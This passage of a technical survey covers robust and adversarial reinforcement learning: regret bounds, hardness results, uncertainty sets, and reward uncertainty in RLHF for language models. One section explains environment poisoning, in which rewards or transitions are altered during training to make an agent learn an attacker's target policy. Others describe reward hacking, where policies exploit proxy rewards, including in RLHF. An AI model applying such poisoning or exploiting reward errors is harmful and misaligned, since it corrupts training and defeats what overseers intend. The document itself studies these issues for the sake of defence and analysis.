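The errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which probably makes the methods that crashed most look more accurate than they were. According to the caption, the crash rates are based on 20 episodes, but neither 12 nor 16 per cent of 20 is a whole number. If the new method flew only 20 episodes, its zero crashes are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent. The method also takes more computation per step than PPO because it runs the whole ensemble.

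## Rewards and transitions that are changed during learning

Robust planning assumes that the designer knows the uncertainty set and fixes the policy in advance. A learning agent may have no such set. The rewards and transition probabilities can change between episodes because other agents adapt, conditions shift or someone interferes with training, and the agent can only adjust its policy afterwards.

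Suppose learning takes $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. Before episode $k$, an adversary picks a kernel $P_k$ and a reward function $r_k$, and the agent picks a policy $\pi_k$ without seeing them. The usual measure of success is the regret:

$$\text{Regret}_K=\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\pi,P_k,r_k)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\pi_k,P_k,r_k).$$

The first sum is the total return of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the regret grows more slowly than $K$, the agent's average shortfall against that policy shrinks to zero. Low regret does not guarantee a high return, because the fixed policy faces the same changes. For example, the regret is zero if the adversary sets every reward to zero.

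### When only the rewards change

With a fixed kernel, each policy has the same occupancy measure in every episode. The return is linear in the reward, so the total return of a policy is $\langle\mu^\pi,\sum_k r_k\rangle$, and the best fixed policy in hindsight is an optimal policy for the average reward function. The possible occupancy measures form a fixed convex set, so the agent's task is online linear optimisation, in which it repeatedly picks a point in the set and then learns the linear function that determines its return.

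Always playing the policy with the highest total reward so far can fail badly. Suppose the left branch of a fork gives a reward of 0.5 in the first episode and the right branch gives 0. After that, exactly one branch gives a reward of 1 in each episode, alternating between right and left, and the other gives 0. An agent that follows this rule gets no reward from the second episode onwards, although always taking the same branch would have given about 0.5 per episode.

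The remedy is to change the policy slowly. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, trace the method based on occupancy measures to a 2013 paper by Zimin and Neu. After each episode the agent solves

$$\mu_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\mu}\ \eta\,\langle\mu,r_k\rangle-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\Vert\,\mu_k),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. For a single choice among $N$ options, this multiplies the probability of each option by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales. The regret is then at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta K/8$, and the best step size gives $\sqrt{K\ln N/2}$. With two branches and 10,000 episodes, that is 59. Four times as many episodes only double it.

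Earlier work by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, published in 2009, obtained a square-root bound by using a rule of this kind in every state, each learning from its state's action values. According to *Online learning with dynamics* (2020), the agent in their problem knows the kernel and acts without episodes, and the effect of the starting state must fade at some minimum rate under every policy.

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019), the agent does not know the kernel and sees only the rewards of the actions it takes (bandit feedback). It therefore extends the method by keeping a set of kernels that fit its data and estimating the rewards it did not see. The algorithm works with losses (1 minus the reward) and divides each observed loss by the probability of visiting the state-action pair where it occurred. If the agent visits a pair in a tenth of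 the episodes and the loss there is 0.5, the estimate is 5 in those episodes and 0 in the others, which is correct on average. The agent doesn't know the exact visit probability, so it divides by the largest probability consistent with its data. This makes rarely visited pairs look slightly better than they are, which encourages the agent to try them.

When the transition kernel never changes, Schlisselberg and colleagues recover a regret bound of about $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring logarithms, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. This bound holds no matter how much the rewards change. If the rewards are mostly random draws from a fixed distribution, the agent can do better. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of the form $U+\sqrt{UC}$ plus a smaller term, where $C$ is the total amount by which an adversary corrupts the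 losses. $U$ grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of episodes, but it is large if the best action in some state is only slightly better than the second best.

### Why changing transitions are different

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.4 or try to pass two gates to reach a reward of 1. Both gates are open in odd episodes and closed in even ones, so trying the gates earns 0.5 on average. Under the average transition kernel, each gate is open half the time independently of the other. The agent would then pass both gates only a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 0.25, and would choose the 0.4 instead. Unlike averaging the rewards, averaging the kernels can therefore change a policy's total return.

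The method for changing rewards also relies on a fixed set of possible occupancy measures. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that when the transitions change too, this set changes between episodes, and so does the occupancy measure of a given policy.

If the agent sees the full kernel and reward function after each episode, it can still treat every deterministic policy as a separate option and score each one. There are $A^{HS}$ such policies, and each return is at most $H$, so the bound for $N$ options becomes $H\sqrt{KHS\ln A/2}$. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The agent therefore does not need exponentially many episodes, but it may need more computation than is feasible. With 10 states, 10 steps and two actions, it would have to track $2^{100}$ policies.

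A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid this. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) showed that an efficient algorithm would also solve a problem on which some cryptography relies. The problem is to predict the parity of the bits at some secret positions in a string (whether the number of ones there is odd) from examples whose labels are sometimes wrong. The best known algorithm for it takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ for $n$ bits. Even-Dar and colleagues had earlier claimed a hardness result but retracted it because of an error in the proof.

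The proof turns each string into a graph with two tracks, a and b. The agent starts on track a and may switch tracks wherever the string has a 1, but must stay on its track wherever the string has a 0. If the label is $y$, the loss is $y$ for finishing on track a and $1-y$ for finishing on track b. A policy that switches at the secret positions whenever it can will finish on track b exactly when the parity is 1, so it has a loss only when the label is wrong. For the string 10101 with secret positions 1, 2 and 3, it switches twice and finishes on track a, as it should because the parity is 0. An efficient algorithm with low regret would do almost as well as this policy, so it would predict noisy parities.

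The problem is hard even though the agent in this construction sees each graph before it moves. The construction requires both the graphs and the costs to vary adversarially. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for adversarial graphs that the agent sees in advance, provided the costs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Its regret grows like $\sqrt K$ even against the best path in each episode. They give another algorithm for the case where both vary but the adversary uses only a few different graphs. Its regret is proportional to the number of graphs times $\sqrt K$.

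### A lock that gives no feedback

When the agent sees only the transitions it experiences, even unlimited computation does not help. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that the regret of any algorithm can be as large as a constant times

$$\min\big(\sqrt{2^H K},\ K\big).$$

The construction resembles a combination lock. At each step there are two states, labelled 0 and 1, one of which is on the winning path. A fixed secret string of $H$ bits determines the correct action for each label. One wrong action takes the agent off the path for the rest of the episode, and the agent gets the high reward only at the end of the path. Before each episode, the adversary tosses a coin for every step to decide which label is on the path.

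The agent therefore sees a random sequence of zeros and ones whether or not it is still on the path. It can learn only from the final reward, so each of the $2^H$ possible strings is like a separate arm of a slot machine. With 20 steps there are about a million strings, and the regret grows in proportion to $K$ until the agent has played about that many episodes.

If the kernel were fixed, the agent would have only about $4H$ transitions to learn, one for each action in each state, and could then plan a route to the reward. If the kernel changed but the agent saw all of it after each episode, the agent could read the secret string from it. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove more generally that the exponential regret comes from the agent seeing only its own transitions. The exponential regret disappears when the agent sees the full kernel after each episode, even if it still sees only its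 own rewards.

Changes that don't look erratic can also make learning hard. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) describes a game in which the regret can be of order $\min(K,2^H)$ even though the opponent follows one fixed strategy and the learner sees all its actions. This can happen if the strategy depends on the history of the episode, because the opponent's memory then acts as a hidden state.

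Tian and colleagues respond by comparing the agent with a lower benchmark, the return it could guarantee against any opponent, instead of with the best policy in hindsight. They give an efficient algorithm whose regret against this benchmark grows like $K^{2/3}$. The benchmark is the robust value for an s-rectangular set. The algorithm does not need to know the set, and its regret bound does not depend on how many choices the opponent has. However, if the opponent is mild, the agent may earn far less than the best fixed policy and still have no regret against this benchmark.

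### Limits on how much or where the transitions change

Another way to avoid exponential regret is to limit how much the adversary can change the kernel. Let $C^P$ be the distance of the kernels from some fixed kernel, summed over all episodes. Schlisselberg and colleagues credit Tiancheng Jin and colleagues with a 2023 algorithm whose regret is about $\sqrt K+C^P$, up to factors that do not depend on $K$. The rewards may change without limit. If the adversary replaces the kernel completely in 50 of 10,000 episodes, the second term is of the same order as the first. But if it controls a single state in every episode, $C^P$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the bound no longer guarantees sublinear regret.

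Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, allow a completely different kernel in every episode and prove that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^H K}$. This is sublinear in $K$ but exponential in the episode length $H$. Their benchmark is also stronger because it includes policies with memory. These may be able to identify the current kernel from the first few transitions.

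Schlisselberg and colleagues assume that the adversary controls the transitions at only $\Lambda$ of the steps, while an unknown but fixed kernel governs the rest. They restore a fixed set to optimise over by splitting each visit probability in two. For every possible record $c$ of what happened at the adversarial steps, let $\mu(s,a,c)$ be the probability of reaching the pair $(s,a)$ with that record if the adversary's transitions go as $c$ says. Let $\varrho_k(c)$ be the probability that they do so in episode $k$. The ordinary visit probability in episode $k$ is then

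$$q_k(s,a)=\sum_c\mu(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c).$$

Only the second factor changes between episodes, so the algorithm can treat $\varrho_k(c)$ times the loss as the loss of episode $k$. This turns a change of transitions into a change of losses. Reward functions on the original states could not do this for all policies at once. The method needs a larger table, with an entry for every record, and the regret grows with the size of the table.

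For 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the bounds imply the following numbers of episodes before the average regret falls to 1 out of a possible 10, if one leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Steps with adversarial transitions | Episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 million |
| 1 | 1.0 million |
| 3 in a row | 8.8 million |
| All (bound of Wang and colleagues) | 10 billion |

For consecutive steps, the table uses the theorem's bound, which the proof sketch supports. The abstract states a bound that is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$. The algorithm must be given the set of adversarial steps. Without it, Schlisselberg and colleagues' method adds a term that grows like $K^{2/3}$, which they believe is not optimal.

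### Tampering with training

An adversary may also want the agent to learn a particular policy, not just to earn less reward. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze (2020) study an attacker who does this by altering the rewards or transitions during training, while trying to keep the changes small. They give upper and lower bounds on how large the changes must be, both for an agent that plans in the altered model and for one that learns from altered feedback. They conclude that the attacker can easily teach any target policy "under mild conditions". The related paper *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) contrasts such attacks with reward shaping, which does not change the optimal policy.

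If the size of the changes is unlimited, an attacker can always make the target policy optimal by changing the rewards. The value of the target policy depends only on the rewards of its own actions, so the attacker can leave those unchanged and reduce the reward of every other action by slightly more than that action's advantage over the target policy.

Through the transitions, success depends on the model. In the machine example, the best policy is to run fast and to repair the machine when it breaks. The table shows what it takes to make a different action strictly better in one of the two states:

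| Action the attacker wants | Change to the rewards | Change to the transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Run slowly | cut the reward for running fast by more than 0.6 | impossible |
| Leave the machine broken | cut the reward for repairing by more than 0.43 | make repairs fail more than 30% of the time |

The immediate reward for running fast is 1 higher than for running slowly. With a discount factor of 0.5, the attacker must therefore make the next state after running fast worth over 2 less than the next state after running slowly. But if running slowly is the best action, no state is worth more than 4, and a broken machine is always worth at least 2 because the operator can leave it broken and receive 1 per step. The difference is then at most 2, so the attacker can at best produce a tie. A transition attack needs large enough differences in state value, which a model may not have. Any theorem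 that guarantees success through transitions alone must have conditions that exclude cases like the one in the first row.

The better the agent's learning algorithm, the fewer steps an attacker has to alter. Suppose the attacker alters only the actions it wants the agent to avoid, making each worse than the target action by at least some margin. Each time the agent takes one of these actions, its regret in the altered model grows by at least that margin. If the margin is 0.1, the agent takes them at most 590 times on average over any number of episodes for which its regret is at most 59. In all other steps, the rewards and transitions are unaltered.

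The regret in that calculation uses the altered rewards, so an agent with low regret on this measure has learned the attacker's policy. Schlisselberg and colleagues cite results by Wei and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues that put the best achievable regret, measured against the original model, at order $\sqrt K+C^L+C^P$, where $C^L$ is the total corruption of the losses. Tampering that continues through every episode makes the corruption proportional to $K$, even if it affects only one action in one state. The agent cannot tell from its experience alone whether such tampering is happening or the altered model is the true one.

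## Matching the adversary to the source of error

The designer often knows more than the agent about where an error is likely to come from. For example, worn tyres change how a car responds to the controls, and so change the transition probabilities, whereas a badly written objective changes the rewards. An adversary that makes the wrong kind of change can leave the agent vulnerable to the real error, or make it cautious about something that cannot happen.

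### Physics, goals and other agents

Errors in a simulator's masses or friction coefficients call for a transition adversary, but the same few numbers apply in every state. A rectangular adversary, which picks the worst case separately for each state, could make the same road icy wherever the car has to brake and rough wherever it has to climb. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, say that this can be highly conservative, so their factor model links the states. If a walking robot is rewarded for the distance it covers, extra mass also lowers the reward for a step, so the designer should keep that reward as a function of the next state.

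Errors in a hand-written reward are also usually coupled across states. A designer who gives comfort too little weight relative to speed makes the same mistake in every state, so the natural uncertainty set is a range of weights.

If the goal may have moved, the adversary should choose from a list of reward functions, one for each possible position. At the fork where the agent makes nine discounted visits to its branch, suppose one branch gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. If the agent doesn't know which is which, tossing a coin to choose guarantees an expected return of 4.5. The smallest rectangular set that contains both reward functions also contains one in which neither branch gives any reward, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Gadot and colleagues warn of the same effect in a driving task, where a rectangular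 reward set could keep a car from approaching its goal. If the episode ends at the goal, moving the goal also changes the transitions.

Other agents affect both the reward and the next state. If the learner and another agent act at the same time, the possible models form an s-rectangular set, with one member for each way the other agent might mix its actions. The reward and the transition come from the same mixture, so the adversary cannot choose them independently. Planning for the worst case in this set assumes that the other agent works against the learner, even if it is actually cooperative. The set also excludes agents whose behavior depends on earlier events in the episode, unless the designer includes those events in the state.

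### An obstacle as a penalty or as a blocked move

Some errors can be modeled as changes to either the rewards or the transition probabilities. Suppose a short route reaches a goal worth 10 in two steps and a long route reaches it in four. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the routes are worth 8.1 and 6.56. The designer worries that there may be an obstacle in the cell that the short route crosses after one step.

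If the obstacle is a penalty $c$ for entering the cell, the agent takes the long route once $c$ exceeds 1.71. If the obstacle blocks each attempt with probability $e$ and the agent keeps trying, the short route is worth $8.1(1-e)/(1-0.9e)$, so the agent takes the long route once $e$ exceeds 0.70.

When the goal's value rises to 100, the penalty must exceed 17.1 to keep the agent out of the cell, while the threshold for blocking is still 0.70. An agent trained with a penalty of 5 avoids the cell when the goal is worth 10 but heads straight for it when the goal is worth 100. If the obstacle is really a wall, the agent then gets stuck and earns nothing. A penalty suits an obstacle the agent can cross at a loss of reward, such as a toll or a fragile floor, but a wall should be modeled as a change in the transition probabilities.

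### Setting the budget

When a model comes from data, the number of observations can set the limit for each state-action pair. Suppose an action has $k$ possible next states and the agent has observed it $N$ times. The total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities also equals the largest amount by which any group of next states is over-represented. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, a given group is over-represented by more than $e$ with probability at most $e^{-2Ne^2}$, where the base of the power is Euler's number. There are $2^k-2$ groups, apart from the empty one and the one with every state. The radius

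$$e=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((2^k-2)/\delta\big)}{2N}}$$

therefore covers the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. For rewards that lie within a range of width $w$, the corresponding limit is $w\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$.

The two-state machine has four state-action pairs, each with an unknown reward and an unknown transition distribution. To be 95 per cent sure of all eight at once, the designer can set $\delta=0.05/8$ for each. If observed rewards for each action vary within a range of width 1, the limits are:

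| Quantity | 100 observations per action | 10,000 observations per action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Transitions, 2 possible next states | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Transitions, 10 possible next states | 0.245 | 0.0245 |
| Transitions, 100 possible next states | 0.61 | 0.061 |

The policy "run fast, repair when broken" has a nominal value of 5 when the machine starts out running. If the estimates equal the nominal values, the policy's guaranteed value from that state is 4.2 with 100 observations per action and 4.9 with 10,000.

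The transition limit grows with the number of next states because the set must contain the entire distribution, but the agent only needs the average next value. For a value function fixed before the data were collected, the estimate of this average after 100 observations is off by at most 0.17 times the range of values, however many next states there are. However, the agent calculates its values from the same data, so using this smaller limit takes a more careful proof.

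A Kullback-Leibler ball cannot cover outcomes that are missing from the data, and an outcome with probability 0.01 is missing from 100 observations 37 per cent of the time.

All these limits describe only sampling error. If a simulator has the wrong friction, a million runs will shrink the radius to almost zero around the wrong transition kernel. The designer then needs a measured range for the friction itself.

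When failures are occasional, the budget can limit the number of deviations. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) uses this limit to trade off risk against value. A limit of zero gives the nominal policy, and the maximum limit gives the fully uncoupled one. If a path has 20 uncertain states and each deviates independently with probability 0.05, at most three deviate 98 per cent of the time, but a policy planned against an uncoupled adversary guards against all 20 deviating.

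### When rewards and transitions are both uncertain

The simplest joint set is a product, in which the adversary picks any reward function from one set and any kernel from another. This can be too pessimistic when the reward and the kernel depend on the same cause. Suppose the exact speed of the machine's "fast" setting is unknown. A higher speed produces more but causes more breakdowns, so the reward is $3+0.3t$ and the probability of staying in operation is $0.6-0.1t$, where $t$ increases with speed and lies between −1 and 1. The running machine is then worth at least 4.70. A product set lets the adversary combine the output of the lowest speed with the breakdown rate of the highest, which reduces the worst-case value to 4.32. An owner who plans with the product set would therefore accept an offer of 4.5, although the machine is worth more than that at every possible speed.

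Product uncertainty sets also overstate the combined effect of independent errors. If the reward and transition errors have independent, normally distributed effects on the return, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, covering each effect separately with 95 per cent probability requires allowances of 0.49 and 0.66, or 1.15 in total. The combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an allowance of 0.82 covers it with the same probability.

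Linked sets are harder to solve. As Grand-Clément explains, an uncertain kernel forces the agent to work with value functions instead of occupancy measures, so the reward part of the set must be s-rectangular too. The speed example meets this condition because the unknown number affects only one state. The ensemble of Lin and colleagues could be used to build linked sets from data, since each network predicts the next state and the reward together. Taking both predictions from the same network would keep them linked.

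### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the text with that token added, so the transitions are known exactly.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is not known exactly. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty that keeps the language model near a reference version. Adding that penalty is equivalent to training against an adversary that chooses the reward from the set of reward functions derived earlier.

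Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, add a second reward adversary. They replace the single score for an answer with a distribution of possible scores, such as those from several reward models. An adversary may shift this distribution towards low scores but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The answer's effective score is then

$$-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

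the same formula as for a KL penalty on transitions, with scores in place of next-state values. For large $\beta$ this is the average score, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Developers already used all three rules as heuristics.

The normal formula can fail badly when a few models disagree with the rest. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 and two give it 0:

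| $\beta$ | Exact effective score | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.96 |

The last value is below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, where they expect poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent. They also propose setting $\beta$ to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. But that coefficient reflects how far the developer lets the policy move, not how wrong the reward model is. The paper is theoretical and reports no training runs.

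Taking the lowest score can also make the choice of answer depend on an arbitrary constant, because human comparisons determine only differences between scores. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 2. The lowest scores are 1 and 2, which favour the second answer. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes none of the preferences it predicts, but the lowest scores become 5 and 4, which favour the first. The models' scores therefore need a common zero for each prompt. As with ensembles of transition models, a mistake that all the reward models share goes undetected.

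Several methods from 2025 protect against a change in the data instead. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes an adversary that changes the distribution of training comparisons while the reward model learns, and the distribution of prompts while the policy learns. In MDP terms, the second change affects only the starting state. If the policy could choose its answers to each prompt independently, the same policy would be best for every mix of prompts. The adversary matters because one network with shared parameters has to handle all prompts. The policy step also takes the fitted reward model as given, so it does not protect against errors in that model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its methods are effective when preferences shift, but leaves reward hacking, the exploitation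 of errors in the reward, to future work. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) lists both problems among the weaknesses of standard RLHF, along with the assumption that one reward function can represent many different people. To represent different groups, a list with one reward function per group would work better than a ball around their average.

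The transitions become uncertain once a model searches the web, runs code or waits for a user's reply, because something else then writes part of the text. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) treat today's RLHF as a single decision, where penalising a change in actions is the same as penalising a change in visits. They expect the two penalties to differ with tools and longer conversations. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the original at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits can catch such drift, but it is calculated from visits in the training environment, so it does not protect against a tool that behaves differently after release.

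### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as the model before RLHF. They call a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

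This defines a coupled reward set. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The true reward is then $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let $p$ be a new policy's average proxy reward, and let $D$ be the chi-squared divergence of its visit frequencies from those of the base policy. The most harmful error is lowest where the new policy has increased its visits for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case:

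$$r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-p^2}.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues had proved the simpler lower bound $\big(p-\sqrt{(1-r^2)D}\big)/r$. This bound and the exact formula are positive for the same policies, those with $p>\sqrt{(1-r^2)D}$. The exact formula therefore does not certify any more policies as better than the base, though it can rank policies differently.

Strong optimisation quickly uses up this guarantee. Suppose the base policy's proxy scores are normally distributed, $r=0.7$, and the new policy picks at random from the highest-scoring share of answers:

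| Share of answers kept | Proxy gain $p$ | Divergence $D$ | True gain if the errors are independent of the proxy | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 1.23 | −0.51 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 99 | 1.87 | −4.98 |

Long answers make the divergence grow much faster. If the base model chooses between two tokens with equal probability 100 times and the new model always picks the same one, $D$ is about $10^{30}$, while the KL divergence is only 69. If the new model instead chooses between them with probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, $D$ is still 1.7.

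Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments with five random seeds each. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the unregularised policy raised it by blocking cars from joining the motorway. For RLHF, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

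| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on state-action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

The penalty on visits clearly helps in the glucose and tomato tasks. In RLHF, its advantage over the KL penalty (0.13) is smaller than the KL penalty's standard deviation across seeds (0.27). The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, chosen using the true reward, which a developer would not know. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train directly on the larger reward model because it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. So the experiment shows protection under moderate optimisation pressure but has no reliable measure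 of success under strong pressure.

Liu and colleagues trained on the exact worst case and compared the result with Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, ORPO. They report rewards relative to the base policy, which scores 0 in both the true reward and the worst case:

| | True reward, ORPO | True reward, exact method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
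| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| RLHF | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The new method has a much better worst case, but it earns less true reward in traffic and RLHF. Its worst case is also negative in every environment, although an exact solution could never score below 0. By this measure, keeping the base policy would have been safer.

There are other signs that training did not solve the stated problem. In the traffic task, a policy trained for a correlation of 0.9 scored about −9,330 when tested at 0.9, while one trained for 0.3 scored −22 on the same test. In RLHF, the reported proxy gain and worst case imply a $D$ of about 0.9, at which no reward function in the set allows a gain of more than about 1, yet the reported true gain is 5.38. Either the estimate of the divergence was far too low or the rewards were on different scales.

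Liu and colleagues obtained positive guarantees with a smaller set of possible rewards, in which the true reward is a sum of known features with non-negative weights. The worst case was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These values fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the test used the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from training. Liu and colleagues also say that there is no principled way to choose $r$. One could estimate it by comparing the proxy with careful human judgements of the base policy's behaviour, but those judgements would give no information about behaviour that the base policy never shows.

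### Errors, sets and penalties

| Source of error | Adversary | Set | Resulting penalty | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong masses or friction | transitions | a range of parameters shared by all states | how strongly the next state's value depends on the parameters | effects that no parameter describes |
| Kernel estimated from few data | transitions | total variation ball for each state-action pair, with a radius based on counts | expected loss when probability moves to the worst state | data from the wrong environment |
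| Hand-written reward | rewards | a shared ball, or a range of feature weights | norm of the occupancy measure for the ball | a missing feature |
| Learned reward model | rewards | the set behind a KL penalty, or a distribution of scores | KL divergence from the reference policy, or a deduction for disagreement | a mistake that all the models share |
| Proxy with known correlation | rewards | errors uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy | $\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{D-p^2}$ | strong optimisation, or a wrong $r$ |
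| Moved goal | rewards, and transitions if the episode ends there | a list of possible goals | the gap between the nominal return and the lowest return on the list | a goal that is not on the list |
| Other agents | both, linked | s-rectangular, one member for each mixture of their actions | loss against their most harmful mixture | cooperative agents, or opponents with memory |
| Tools and users | transitions | possible replies to each message | drop in the expected value of the next state | replies that nobody anticipated |
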